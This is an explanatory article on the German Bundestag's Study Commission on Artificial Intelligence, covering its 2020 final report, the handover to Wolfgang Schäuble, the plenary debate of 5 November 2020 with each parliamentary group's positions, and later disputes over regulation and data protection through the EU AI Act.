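# How the German Bundestag Received the Final Report of Its Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence

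## The commission, its report and the handover of 28 October 2020

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary body of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. From 2018 to 2020 it studied how AI was changing the economy, the state and daily life. Nineteen members of the Bundestag and nineteen outside experts sat on it, and Daniela Kolbe, a Social Democrat, chaired it. Kolbe handed its final report of about 800 pages to the President of the Bundestag, Wolfgang Schäuble, on 28 October 2020. On 5 November the plenary debated the report for an hour and then took note of it, which ends the Bundestag's consideration of a report without approving or rejecting it.

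A Bundestag brochure lists the parliament's study commissions (Enquete-Kommissionen) from 1969 on. Under § 56 of the Bundestag's Rules of Procedure (*GO-BT*), these commissions prepare decisions on extensive and important subjects. The Bundestag may set one up, and must do so if a quarter of its members ask for it. The parliamentary groups (Fraktionen, the organised members of one party or of allied parties) agree on the outside experts, and the Bundestag's President appoints them. If the groups cannot agree, each names experts in proportion to its size. Under the rules, there should be no more than nine experts. The AI commission had more than twice as many, so the Bundestag evidently did not treat this limit as binding.

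Experts on a study commission have the same legal standing as its parliamentarians, as the Bundestag's rules committee decided in 1999. A 1998 decision confirmed that every member may write a dissenting vote (Sondervotum), a statement that departs from the agreed text, and have it printed in the report. In 1994 the committee had also decided that a study commission prepares existing knowledge for parliament's use and is not a research institute. A commission is therefore a political body that includes specialists, and nobody should expect those specialists to be neutral, since the parliamentary groups choose them.

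In 2020 the Bundestag had six parliamentary groups. The Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) governed with the Social Democrats (SPD), and the right-wing AfD, the liberal FDP, the Left and the Greens formed the opposition. The commission's experts came from companies, universities, associations and unions. They included the roboticist Sami Haddadin of the Technical University of Munich, Lothar Schröder, who sat on the national board of the services union ver.di until September 2019, and Susanne Dehmel, an executive of the digital industry association Bitkom.

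The Bundestag set up the commission on 26 June 2018. According to the Bundestag's (2020) English summary of the report, the members were first to reach a common understanding of the technology, then to investigate its present and future effects on society, the economy and the environment, and finally to develop recommendations for lawmakers together. The commission therefore had to find text on which governing and opposition groups could agree.

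### The duty to report in time for a debate

Paragraph 4 of § 56 requires a study commission to submit its report early enough for the Bundestag to debate it before the electoral term ends. If a commission cannot finish, it must submit an interim report, and the Bundestag then decides whether the work continues. The Rules of Procedure have changed since 2020, but the version that the Bundestag published in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October 2025 keeps § 56 word for word.

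Paragraph 4 secures only a debate (Aussprache). It does not require a vote on the recommendations, a referral to the standing committees or an answer from the government. The deadline still matters because a commission ends with the term in which the Bundestag created it. The rules committee held in 1981 that a commission's report does not lapse with the term. However, a newly elected Bundestag can take up an old report only if someone tables a motion to do so. The AI commission delivered its report nearly a year before the next election, due in autumn 2021.

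The plenary had already discussed the commission's work once. On 20 December 2019, Bitkom (2019) commented on "today's" Bundestag debate on the interim report, and TMF (2019), a medical research association, noted that the commission was officially presenting its first interim results. Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, wanted implementation to begin the next day, starting with the proposals on health. In a printed paper of April 2020 (Bundestag 2020), members who had put written questions to the government also urged it to act on the commission's recommendations at once, before anything was settled that might run against the common good.

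### What the report contains

The Bundestag published the report as printed paper (Drucksache) 19/23700, dated 28 October 2020. Two commission members, Schröder and Röspel (2020), compiled the most useful short guide to it, a reading version for trade unionists. They explained that hardly anyone could keep an overview of the full text. They count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups, 71 dissenting votes and six replies to dissenting votes. René Röspel led the SPD's members on the commission.

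| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| A | Summary |
| B | Mandate and working methods |
| C.I | General report: data, discrimination and risk, law, ethics, society, sustainability, research, pandemics |
| C.II | Project group 1: business |
| C.III | Project group 2: government, including smart cities and security |
| C.IV | Project group 3: health and nursing care |
| C.V | Project group 4: work, education and research |
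| C.VI | Project group 5: mobility |
| C.VII | Project group 6: media |

The project groups did the detailed work on single fields. The full commission then put the themes that recurred in all of them into the general report. The pandemic disrupted the second half of the schedule. Meetings moved online, and the commission cancelled its focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland. It also added a chapter on AI and the coronavirus.

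The commission chose not to write its own definition of AI and concentrated on learning systems, meaning software whose behaviour depends on training data as well as on what its designers set at the start. It wrote that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities, and that systems were very unlikely to reach them in the short or medium term. The whole report therefore deals with what it calls weak AI, that is, systems already in use in 2020 or realistic within a few years.

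The report's chapter on public administration starts from the constitutional guarantee that courts can review what the state does to a person. To review a discretionary decision, a court has to know the reasons for it. Neural networks did not supply such reasons, so the commission concluded that authorities could not use them for discretionary decisions as long as the networks remained black boxes. Full automation was lawful only where a statute expressly allowed it and prescribed the outcome once certain conditions were met.

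The recommendations are looser. They include a common European strategy, more standards and certification, legal room for testing AI in real settings, and structures through which companies and researchers can share data. In many of them, the commission asks the legislator to examine an issue without saying what to enact. For example, the report recommends checking whether and how far it would make sense to punish people who deliberately re-identify individuals in anonymised data. Hoffmann (2020), in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article on AI and journalism in the weekly *Jungle World*, complained that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures. That criticism is too sweeping for an 800-page report with a list of recommendations in every part, but it is fair for Hoffmann's example from the media chapter, which suggests a digital tax without describing one.

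One of the dissenting votes concerns data, which machine learning depends on. The agreed text held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had struck a balance between data protection and innovation, and that this balance should stay, with codes of conduct and certificates to resolve legal doubts. The CDU/CSU, the largest governing group, dissented from the legal chapter's recommendations, which contain this passage, and from the data section of the summary. Eight CDU/CSU members of the Bundestag and six experts, including Dehmel, signed the dissent. Together they made up more than a third of the commission and included much of the group's delegation.

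### The final vote and the public presentation

Even so, the commission adopted the report. Hoffmann reports that all groups approved it except the Left, which abstained, so the CDU/CSU, the SPD, the AfD, the FDP and the Greens voted in favour. Petra Sitte, who sat on the commission for the Left, objected that the report defined Germany's development merely as a competition with the United States and China. The vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a group that disliked a chapter could print its objection in the report and still vote for the whole, as the CDU/CSU did.

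The date of the vote is less certain than its result. *The AI-Study Commission published its final report*, a notice from the Munich robotics institute MIRMI, gives 26 October as the publication date and links to an item with a German headline saying that the commission has adopted its final report. This suggests a vote on or before 26 October. The summary has a footnote to a web page last consulted on 13 October, so editing continued until at least then. If the commission voted on the finished text, it did so between those two dates.

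By that time the public had seen the main findings. On 25 September, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020), the commission released short versions of the project group reports on work, mobility and media. Three days later it presented its results in the Paul-Löbe-Haus, a parliamentary office building in Berlin, with a livestream and a website for questions from viewers. According to the programme, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), the experts had three half-hour panels and the politicians had two 15-minute slots. Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU), Mario Brandenburg (FDP) and Sitte shared the first slot, and Röspel, Peter Felser (AfD) and Anna Christmann (Greens) shared the second.

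### The handover

The same six politicians came to the handover a month later. A group picture in the photo archive of the Bundestag (2020), taken on 28 October at 12:18, shows Schäuble with Kolbe and one representative of each parliamentary group: Felser, Brandenburg, Christmann, Röspel, Kemmer and Sitte. Sitte attended although the Left had abstained. Stefan Heumann of the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and Dehmel of Bitkom represented the experts. A second picture from the Bundestag (2020), taken at 12:23, shows Kolbe giving Schäuble the report.

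A page on Futurium, a European Commission website, gives 27 October as the date the study commission presented its report. That date probably comes from the summary, since the English summary is dated 27 October and the Futurium page links to the German one. The evidence for 28 October consists of the time-stamped photographs, the date on the printed paper and two press releases issued that day, both of which describe the event as happening "today".

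One of those releases came from the SPD group. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), Röspel said that the 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled for two years. For the SPD the changing world of work had been central, and Röspel listed what the group had achieved there:

- more research on how AI affects the labour market
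- a social and political discussion about the future of social security
- an expansion of co-determination, the right of employees' representatives to a say in company decisions
- more research on how people and machines work together in firms

Only the third item would clearly change anyone's rights. Röspel also wanted to calm the discussion of AI. He said AI frightened many people but was, in the report's words, just the next stage of digitisation.

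Bitkom, an interested party, sent out the other release. The association represents companies that build and sell digital technology, and Dehmel, its executive for law and security, had helped to write the report, signed the dissenting vote on data and attended the handover as one of the two experts. Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a mammoth work and a reference work of lasting use. Berg then said the association wanted the principle of collecting as little data as possible to give way to data availability and "data sovereignty", research funding to concentrate on applications, and a national campaign to educate people about AI.

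Berg most harshly criticised calls for a separate law on AI, which he said went "completely in the wrong direction". He argued that laws should be neutral between technologies, and that where AI posed high risks, each sector's existing rules and authorities should deal with them. The report's position is somewhere between Bitkom's and that of the people Bitkom was attacking. In its recommendations on risk, the commission warns against placing AI systems under blanket suspicion and would confine new requirements to high-risk uses, which is close to Berg's position. But it also recommends that Germany press for a uniform EU strategy on AI risks, with certification and approval procedures, and the summary refers explicitly to uniform regulation throughout Europe.

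Schröder, organised labour's expert on the commission, was about as satisfied as Bitkom. In the reading version, which appeared in November, he used traffic-light colours to show how far he thought the commission had taken up 21 of ver.di's demands on AI. He rated fifteen green, four yellow and two red. The red ones were state-supported part-time work for people in further training and the protection of whistleblowers.

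## The plenary debate of 5 November 2020: what each parliamentary group stressed

The Bundestag debated the report on a Thursday morning, eight days after the handover. Schäuble opened the sitting at nine and, after some procedural matters, called the report as the first main item, with an hour for speeches (Bundestag, 2020). Kolbe, who spoke first, called the slot parliament's prime time. No minister spoke, although the commission had written many of its recommendations for the government.

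Members had other things on their minds during the debate. The US election two days earlier still had no clear winner. Germany was in the first week of its second lockdown, which the federal and state governments had agreed on 28 October, the day of the handover, and the next agenda item was an AfD motion to reverse those decisions. Members could also leave the debate to vote in the lobby for a colleague to join the panel that oversees the intelligence services. Schäuble had given them three hours to vote to prevent crowding. Kemmer, who had led the CDU/CSU's members on the commission, was absent because her maternity leave had just begun. Kolbe mentioned that seven members of the commission had decided to have children during its two years.

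Fifteen members spoke. The numbers show each speaker's place in the order.

| Parliamentary group | Speakers |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Nadine Schön (3), Stefan Sauer (9), Hansjörg Durz (13), Marc Biadacz (15) |
| SPD | Daniela Kolbe (1), René Röspel (7), Elvan Korkmaz-Emre (12), Falko Mohrs (14) |
| AfD | Peter Felser (2), Marc Jongen (8) |
| FDP | Mario Brandenburg (4), Daniela Kluckert (10) |
| Left | Petra Sitte (5) |
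| Greens | Anna Christmann (6), Danyal Bayaz (11) |

The governing groups gave eight of the fifteen speeches, including the last four. During those, the opposition could respond only by heckling, and the Left, whose only speaker had finished early, did so often.

### The SPD and the CDU/CSU

Kolbe spent most of her time recommending the report to the specialist committees, so Röspel set out the SPD's priorities. He began with two questions he said he heard from people who had not thought much about AI, which were whether a machine would take over a job and whether an algorithm would make decisions about them. He admitted that politicians knew fairly little about how many jobs would change, disappear or emerge, and he asked for more research. He gave the example of a company where robots replace ten forklift drivers while twenty jobs appear elsewhere. Despite the net gain, he was concerned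 about the ten drivers and wanted them to be retrained and supported through the change. He also wanted to strengthen co-determination because, he argued, people come to trust AI only by taking part in decisions about it.

Röspel was right to be cautious about the numbers. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), a summary of the findings of the commission's project group on work up to early September, puts the share of German companies using AI in 2020 at only 6 per cent. That is too few to show much about employment in the whole economy. Andreas Steier, a CDU member of the project group, said its recommendations included an ongoing survey of each industry, carried out with business associations, unions and research institutes. Two speakers in the debate still made forecasts, neither giving a source. Jongen (AfD) said nobody could stop AI from eliminating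 millions of jobs. Biadacz (CDU/CSU), who works on labour policy, expected a great many new jobs, including for people without a degree.

Mohrs said the project group on business had written down one economic future it wanted and one it did not, then asked how to reach the first. Its recommendations included test spaces, or "sandboxes", in which companies can try out AI without worrying from the start about everything that might be forbidden. Mohrs insisted that each trial have a clearly defined purpose and ridiculed the idea of setting aside every rule that got in the way. He also wanted research to reach small and medium-sized companies, which often lack the know-how to use it. Korkmaz-Emre, the SPD's remaining speaker, dealt mainly with regulation and data protection.

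For the CDU/CSU, Schön asked for an approach that starts from opportunities. The European Union had proposed an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust" for AI, and Schön wanted to add an ecosystem of agility, with room for experiments and freer use of data. Sauer was more concerned with whether the public would accept AI. In his view, transparency creates trust, trust creates a sense of security, and people accept a technology once they see what it does for them. He thought many Germans did not realise they already used AI for translation, navigation and speech recognition, and he asked for more information and education.

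Durz made the CDU/CSU's most specific proposals. He said that everybody talks about social media polarising the public, but scholars have hardly been able to study it because they cannot get the networks' data, an obstacle the report also names. Without such research, he argued, politicians could not write the right rules for online debate. Some media already used AI to write sports results, weather and traffic news, and Durz wanted AI-written texts to be labelled. He also wanted journalists and public authorities to be able to tell beyond doubt whether digital material was genuine. Steier's list of proposals from the commission's media group includes an independent body to help with technical checks on the origin and authenticity of media content. Durz added that the coalition was already turning some of the report's recommendations into law.

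Biadacz closed the debate by speaking about AI in medicine and training. He said AI was already saving lives by helping doctors read images faster, and he promoted MILLA, his parliamentary group's planned learning platform, which would use AI to tailor courses to individuals.

### The survey behind Schön's opening

Schön opened by citing a current study that she said showed Germans saw AI far more positively than when the Bundestag set up the commission two years before. At that time, about half had been optimistic and half very sceptical; now two in three wanted to use the opportunities. She conceded that it would be presumptuous to give the commission all the credit, but thought the debate in parliament had mattered a great deal.

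She did not name the study, but it was very probably the telephone survey of 1,004 people reported in Bitkom's press release *Die Menschen wollen KI* (28 September 2020). In it, 68 per cent saw AI mainly as an opportunity, up from 48 per cent three years earlier. Steier had linked the survey to the commission on the day it came out, writing that it suggested decisive progress in public understanding and acceptance.

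The trouble is the year in between. Berg and Dehmel (2020), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the slides for Bitkom's press conference, show the whole series:

| Year | Mainly an opportunity | Mainly a danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 48% | 47% |
| 2018 | 62% | 35% |
| 2020 | 68% | 29% |

The even split that Schön remembered dates from 2017, before the commission existed. The commission first met on 27 September 2018, and exactly two months later Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018) reported the 62 per cent. So 14 of the 20 points came before the commission could have had any noticeable influence, and six came during its work. With about a thousand respondents in each survey, chance alone can produce a difference of around four points between two surveys. The later rise is therefore probably real, but it is small, and nothing in the survey connects it with the commission. Steier also left out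 the 2018 figure for opportunity and compared directly with 2017, although he gave the 2018 figures for how many people had heard of AI and could explain it.

Schön also chose the most positive figure. In the same survey, 44 per cent saw AI in the workplace mainly as a danger, 73 per cent expected it to bring tighter control of employees, and 65 per cent expected job losses. These answers fit the concerns Röspel reported from his conversations and suggest that people worried about being monitored at work at least as much as about being replaced. 85 per cent also wanted Germany to test AI especially thoroughly and allow it only after approval, which makes it harder to use the survey to argue for lighter regulation.

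In Bitkom's *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026), 69 per cent of respondents see AI mainly as an opportunity, down from 74 per cent the year before and almost exactly the same share as in 2020.

### The AfD

Felser began by saying that Germans use American laptops, search with Google, shop on Amazon and argue about politics on American platforms, while the data travel through Chinese network equipment. He said this was still the case when the commission finished, as it had been when it started. He argued that little would remain of the opportunities in the report unless Europe stopped being a "digital colony". The AfD's first demand was therefore that Europe have its own hardware, software and networks. Felser also asked for better education and for protection of small and medium-sized firms from the big technology companies.

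His other main theme was free speech. He feared that learning systems would suppress unwelcome opinions and exclude the people who expressed them from public debate, and he did not want foreign companies or the German government to have such a tool. As evidence, he said Twitter had temporarily blocked the American president on election day. Durz described the event more precisely by reading out the notice Twitter had attached to a tweet in which Donald Trump accused his opponent of stealing the election. The notice warned that some or all of the content was disputed and might be misleading. Such a warning can still worry a defender of free speech, but it restricts speech much less than a block does.

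Jongen then turned from companies to the state. He said China was using AI to extend its social credit system to every citizen, authority and company, and that the technology made possible a dictatorship the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century could only have dreamed of. He saw the same desire for such control in Germany, because a CDU politician in the state parliament of Bremen had suggested making the government's coronavirus warning app compulsory, with fines for those who refused. Michael Grosse-Brömer of the CDU/CSU called out that this was a crazy comparison. It was a stretch, since the example concerns one regional politician's idea about a contact-tracing app and has little to do with AI.

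Jongen's economic proposals were more conventional. He wanted tax relief and less bureaucracy for start-ups, and a central AI campus, "a German MIT", for top-level research. He complained that the other groups had rejected the campus. He must have meant an earlier refusal, perhaps in the commission, because the research committee's recommendation to reject the AfD's motion on the subject (Bundestag, 2020) is dated 18 November, almost two weeks after the debate.

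### The FDP

Brandenburg's speech for the FDP clearly favoured business. He said the party had fought in the commission for more freedom and better finance for start-ups, and for exempting research from regulation. He praised the chapters on health and mobility but would have liked the report as a whole to be more optimistic. He told the government to start on the report's more than 230 proposals, saying that the FDP would take over at the end of 2021 with its own digital ministry.

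He also objected that some members had repeatedly tried to hand social problems or political wishes over to a technology. AI was a tool, he said, and could not suddenly solve problems that humanity had built up over thousands of years.

Kluckert, who had led one of the project groups, proposed that each federal ministry pick ten uses for AI, put them out to tender and introduce them, so that the state would become a customer for the technology. With fourteen ministries, that would have meant 140 projects. The commission had asked for less. According to Steier's summary, its group on government wanted authorities to examine systematically where AI could help and to share their experience with each other.

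Anyone could check whether a ministry had met Kluckert's quota. But it would make ministries start from the technology and then look for a problem, which is hard to reconcile with the warning Brandenburg had given for the same group earlier in the debate. A ministry with three good uses for AI would still have to find seven more. Kluckert would presumably have answered that ministries left to themselves find none. She said that politicians often raised ethical questions when they were merely too lazy to decide, and she compared AI with the printing press, without which, in her view, farmers and craftsmen would never have risen in society.

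### The Left

Sitte was the only speaker who explained the subject to people listening at home. She said that a computer follows instructions and improves as it processes more data, but the instructions are written and the data chosen by people, who make mistakes and have interests. If the instructions are faulty or the data one-sided, the results will be questionable. She therefore demanded above all that society keep access to the algorithms that influence its decisions, so that it can control them politically.

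Sitte criticised the report out of the same concern. She said The Left had repeatedly been forced to press for a balance between the public good and economic interests, while the majority thought about Germany's position in a market worth billions. With that focus, she argued, AI would deepen existing conflicts. She also did not believe that a few German applications could compete with the concentrated power of the data economy. She wanted Europe to cooperate and to regulate the few platforms that dominate the market.

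Sitte described two models that Europe should avoid. In the Chinese model, she said, the state collects data on people to an unprecedented extent for total political surveillance. In the American one, companies collect just as much to exploit every part of life commercially and to monitor their workers. The comparison supports her point about private power well, but it leaves out the difference between a company and a police state, as a Green speaker soon objected. Sitte also faulted the commission for doing too little about climate change and social division, and criticised its positions on weapons and its late opening to the public. Several later speakers attacked her group for abstaining on the report.

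### The Greens and the sound of a cough

Christmann placed AI in the context of the century's crises, citing forest fires in Germany and California and a pandemic that a high-technology country had not expected to be hit by. Her group, the Greens, had pushed for separate chapters on climate and the coronavirus, and the report has both. She said AI could make wind power more productive and cut traffic emissions. She was also one of the few speakers to mention a drawback of AI, its high energy use, and she wanted efficient data centres running on green electricity. She preferred the report's European outlook to the government's AI strategy, which she considered too national.

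Christmann said that AI could recognise from the sound of a cough whether somebody had Covid-19, and that this offered enormous opportunities for new testing strategies. She gave no source, but a likely one had appeared five weeks before. *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) describes work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used recordings from 5,320 people. The researchers collected the coughs through a website in April and May 2020, turned the sound into numerical features and trained a neural network on them. They hypothesised that the network could identify infected people, even those without symptoms, from a forced cough into a mobile phone, at almost no cost.

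Who sends in recordings can bias the tests. If most of the infected volunteers feel ill and most of the others feel well, a network can separate the two groups by detecting signs of illness in general, without detecting anything specific to the virus. It may also pick up age or sex, if these differ between the groups. In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2021) pointed out that researchers had hardly examined how such biases affect the tests in practice. At Cambridge, they collected their own recordings through an app, together with test results and symptoms, and controlled for factors such as demographics and language.

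The strongest evidence came from Britain, where the UK Health Security Agency had collected one of the largest sets of recordings available. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the sound features had negligible predictive power when researchers compared infected and uninfected people who were alike in other relevant respects. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022) found no evidence that the classifiers screened better than simple symptom checkers. Asking people whether they had a new, persistent cough worked as well as using a computer to analyse its sound.

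The British researchers did not rule out that a better method might one day find a signal. But Christmann told the Bundestag that AI could already find one, and the evidence for that claim was too weak in November 2020 and became weaker afterwards. Her broader request for pools of medical data does not depend on this example. If anything, the episode supports her request, because the British researchers needed good information about the participants to discover the error.

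Bayaz, the second Green speaker, criticized the state's own data. He said economic policy during the pandemic was partly made without current data, since insolvency figures were more than six months old and the latest tax data sometimes dated from 2014. Authorities kept records in different formats, with gaps and without logical links between them, and he said no algorithm could produce good results from such data. His complaint was more modest than the talk of Chinese dictatorship and American giants, but the federal government could have acted on it without waiting for Europe or anyone else.

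He also rejected calls for Europe to keep an equal distance from China and the United States. He said Europe and the United States shared a commitment to democracy and human rights, whatever the state of American politics. He proposed joint projects on speech recognition and on curing cancer.

### People at the centre, made in Europe

One of two phrases that recurred throughout the morning was that people must stand at the centre of AI. Kolbe, Röspel and Mohrs of the SPD used it, as did Sauer, Durz and Biadacz of the CDU/CSU. Felser and Jongen of the AfD accepted it, and Sitte and Christmann expressed the same idea in their own words. The FDP's speakers did not use the phrase, though Brandenburg made a similar point by insisting that AI is a tool.

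Jongen quoted the report's statement that AI should serve people's welfare and dignity and benefit society, and asked who would not want that. In his view, what mattered was how one defined the benefit. The other speeches support his point. Röspel took putting people first to mean retraining and a say at work, while Jongen took it to mean protection from state surveillance. Kolbe thought that trustworthy AI could also be a selling point for German business, and Schön hoped the same for Europe.

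The second phrase was "AI made in Europe", with "made in Germany" as a variant. Every group wanted some European path, though the Left meant regulation and cooperation, and the AfD meant European machines. Only Bayaz said outright that the phrase was too narrow. The wish for European AI has lasted better than any agreement on how to achieve it. In Bitkom's survey of early 2026, 72 per cent of Germans considered the country too dependent on the United States for AI, and 65 per cent wanted an AI from the European Union. Among AI users, 71 per cent used the American ChatGPT and 4 per cent used Le Chat, from the French company Mistral.

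## Where the groups disagreed: regulation, data protection, weapons and the commission's own conduct

Nearly every group wanted people at the centre of AI, but they disagreed about what the law should do to keep them there. The report's dissenting votes already contained much of this argument, and several speakers used their short speeches to defend their own group's dissent or attack another group's. The two governing groups opposed each other on regulation and data protection.

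### Regulation

Schön (CDU/CSU) asked for rules based on the context in which people use an AI system rather than on finely divided risk classes, saying that AI systems differ and much depends on where people use them. Sauer, from the same group, warned that too many rules would weaken competitiveness and innovation.

Brandenburg (FDP) said his group had used dissenting votes sparingly, because it made no sense to seek a compromise for two years and then write an essay on how one would have done everything better. One exception was ex ante regulation, meaning rules that lawmakers write before problems appear. Brandenburg objected to the timing, arguing that AI was not yet common enough in Germany for citizens to judge it for themselves, and that they would learn to do so only by using it. Because Germany trailed in many areas of AI, he compared its calls for regulation to the last runner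 in a race demanding a speed limit for the others.

The comparison is somewhat misleading because European rules also bind American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, so they would slow the leaders there too. Brandenburg could still have replied that large companies can afford lawyers more easily than start-ups can.

The SPD wanted rules that varied with the risk. Röspel appealed to the precautionary principle, under which the state may act against a serious danger before it is proven beyond doubt. Korkmaz-Emre, explaining her group's dissenting vote, said lawmakers should assess the risk that a use of AI poses to individuals and society before defining the requirements. She wanted several levels of risk, since an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon call for different treatment. But she warned against hasty rules. She wanted anyone using algorithmic systems to have to disclose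 it, and lawmakers to develop requirements gradually, for example on accuracy and robustness, as evidence came in.

Sitte (the Left) thought there had been enough preparation. She said models with risk classes already existed for sensitive fields such as healthcare, finance and public institutions, so politicians now had to decide. She argued that they should regulate higher risks more strictly and that the commission should have worked on this more intensively.

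Korkmaz-Emre's own example was an AI system that analyses an MRI scan. When in doubt, she said, nobody can trace why it reached one result and not another. Suppose a hospital uses such a system to mark possible tumours for a radiologist. Korkmaz-Emre would first ask how badly a missed tumour could harm the patient, assign the system to a level, and then set requirements for it. Since only she discussed MRI, the other answers have to be inferences from what the speakers said in general:

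- Schön would look at how the hospital uses the system. Software that advises a radiologist who checks every scan needs different rules from software that decides alone which patients see a doctor.
- Sitte would regulate it strictly from the start, because healthcare is a sensitive field, and would want society to have access to the algorithm.
- Brandenburg would let doctors and patients gain experience with it before lawmakers wrote special rules for AI.

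Schön and Korkmaz-Emre are fairly close. Nobody can estimate the risk of the MRI system without knowing how the hospital uses it, so Korkmaz-Emre has to consider context as well. They differ over whether the law should then assign the system to one of several fixed levels, each with its own duties, or leave more room for rules made for the particular use. In a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprinted, the commission made a recommendation that suited both positions, which was to justify any transparency requirement by how critical the system is in its particular use.

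The MRI system is a harder case for Brandenburg's argument, because a patient cannot find out by using the software whether it reads scans well. The commission also pointed out that existing law, including the EU's regulation on medical devices, already applied to AI, so hospitals could not simply try things out. The groups were therefore arguing about what a law on AI should add to rules that already partly covered the MRI system.

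The European Union answered this with the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, a committee report on a motion by the Left. The Act sorts systems into risk classes largely by use, so the SPD and the CDU/CSU could both find part of their own position in it. Under Article 6, AI in a medical device that an outside body has to check counts as high-risk, which would normally include the MRI system. Its maker has to meet the requirements before selling it, so Brandenburg's objection to rules in advance failed. But Article 113 set the duties on such products to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them. At the end of 2026, the rules for the MRI system are therefore law but do not yet apply.

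German implementation has also taken time. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) wrote a *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026) for a Bundestag hearing on 23 March 2026 about the government's implementing bill. On 10 June, the digital committee reported on a Green motion to speed up implementation (Bundestag, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen*, 2026).

### The same argument in 2023

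In November 2023, with negotiations on the AI Act almost over, the groups repeated much of their 2020 argument. By then the SPD, the Greens and the FDP were governing together. According to the Bundestag digital committee's report *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (2023), the Left wanted an authority to check every high-risk system before it went on sale. It also wanted the high-risk class to include foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many purposes, and the same risk assessment to apply to everything in that class.

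The CDU/CSU responded to the Left's motion by repeating Schön's earlier point about context. It considered emotion recognition sensitive when security authorities use it, but cited a health project with autistic children in southern Germany as a good use. It did not want the law to treat the two alike. The SPD supported several of the Left's demands on transparency and labelling and hoped that the risk-based approach would set an international standard. The Greens wanted legal certainty for companies and a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, but a more flexible solution for foundation models. The FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology, although it accepted that lawmakers had to address the risks. The AfD feared costs that small companies and start-ups could not bear. All five groups voted against the motion.

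The CDU/CSU's own motion also failed a week later. The three governing groups and the Left voted against it, and the AfD abstained. The Bundestag's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) summarises the motion, which praised the European Parliament for moving the Act towards separate rules for each sector. The CDU/CSU pointed out that 73 per cent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China, and asked how Europe could develop more of them. The FDP's position had changed most since Brandenburg's speech. It still opposed overregulation, but it now defended the government's negotiations on a law that sets rules in advance and criticised the CDU/CSU for neglecting civil rights.

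### Data minimisation or "data care"

In the 2020 debate, Schön also defended the CDU/CSU's dissenting vote on data. She wanted to replace data minimisation (Datensparsamkeit), which means collecting no more personal data than a purpose requires, with "data care" (Datensorgfalt). Her proposal included data pools and trustees who manage data on behalf of others. She said this would protect people's personal rights and still meet the needs of the economy and society. The CDU/CSU's *Positionspapier zur Datenstrategie* (2020), published in May, had already called for handling data conscientiously instead of minimising its collection.

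Korkmaz-Emre replied that the GDPR protects people, not data. She had been rather surprised to read some dissenting votes that proposed deleting two of its principles, data minimisation and purpose limitation, which ties the use of data to the purpose they were collected for. She said the regulation had won recognition around the world and data protection could not be scaled back in European AI. The SPD and members of the Left applauded.

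She did not name her coalition partner, but she was clearly criticizing the CDU/CSU's dissent. Its signatories, who included all four of the group's speakers that morning, had dissented from the recommendations in which the commission defended the GDPR's balance. Durz, who spoke next for the CDU/CSU, did not respond to her criticism. He called for smaller competitors and researchers to have more access to the big technology companies' data.

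The hospital example shows why AI developers find the two principles awkward. The hospital took the scans to treat patients. Training software is a different purpose, so it must be compatible with the first or have its own legal justification. Developers may then use only the personal data they need, but with learning systems they often discover during training which data are useful.

Schön's alternative also has a weakness. Careful handling doesn't limit how much data a company may collect, and even a careful company can suffer a break-in, which exposes more records if the company has kept more. Schön would have needed to say what "care" requires before anyone could tell whether it protects patients as well as the rule it was supposed to replace. She would also have needed support in Brussels, because the GDPR is EU law and the Bundestag cannot remove its principles.

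Much of what she wanted did not depend on deleting anything. The report's English summary includes recommendations to promote voluntary data sharing between companies and to set up trust structures for sharing non-personal data. Christmann (Greens) wanted pools of medical data and considered Europe's data protection standards an advantage in building them, because the standards could make the results trustworthy. The coalition therefore disagreed mainly about whether data minimisation should remain the rule for personal data.

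That disagreement also continued in November 2023, when the committee discussed the CDU/CSU motion. The Left complained that the motion would weaken the protection of data and fundamental rights. According to the Bundestag's record, the FDP thought it could be right in some places to give AI more personal data, but only within limits.

### Autonomous weapons

Sitte criticized the report's wording most sharply on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The commission had recommended their *Ächtung*, or proscription, which usually means that states condemn a weapon and agree to give it up. Sitte conceded that negotiators commonly use the term but found it far too vague. She wanted the Bundestag to demand an immediate ban from the federal government and to make that the starting point for negotiations. "We do not want autonomous Terminator systems," she said, to applause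 from her own group and some of the Greens.

No other speaker answered her. Korkmaz-Emre mentioned autonomous weapons only as an example of a high risk, and Sitte did not refer to a dissenting vote on the passage. The closest thing to a reply came from outside the chamber, where Schröder, in the reading version for trade unionists, compared the report with ver.di's demand that autonomous weapons "must be banned" and gave the report a green light.

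Both views are defensible. Schröder was satisfied, presumably because a treaty that proscribes a weapon amounts to a ban. Sitte was concerned about how to reach that ban. A government that merely favours proscription can take part in talks for years without committing itself, but if it demands a ban, others can see when it backs down. However, a ban that Germany adopted alone would bind only Germany.

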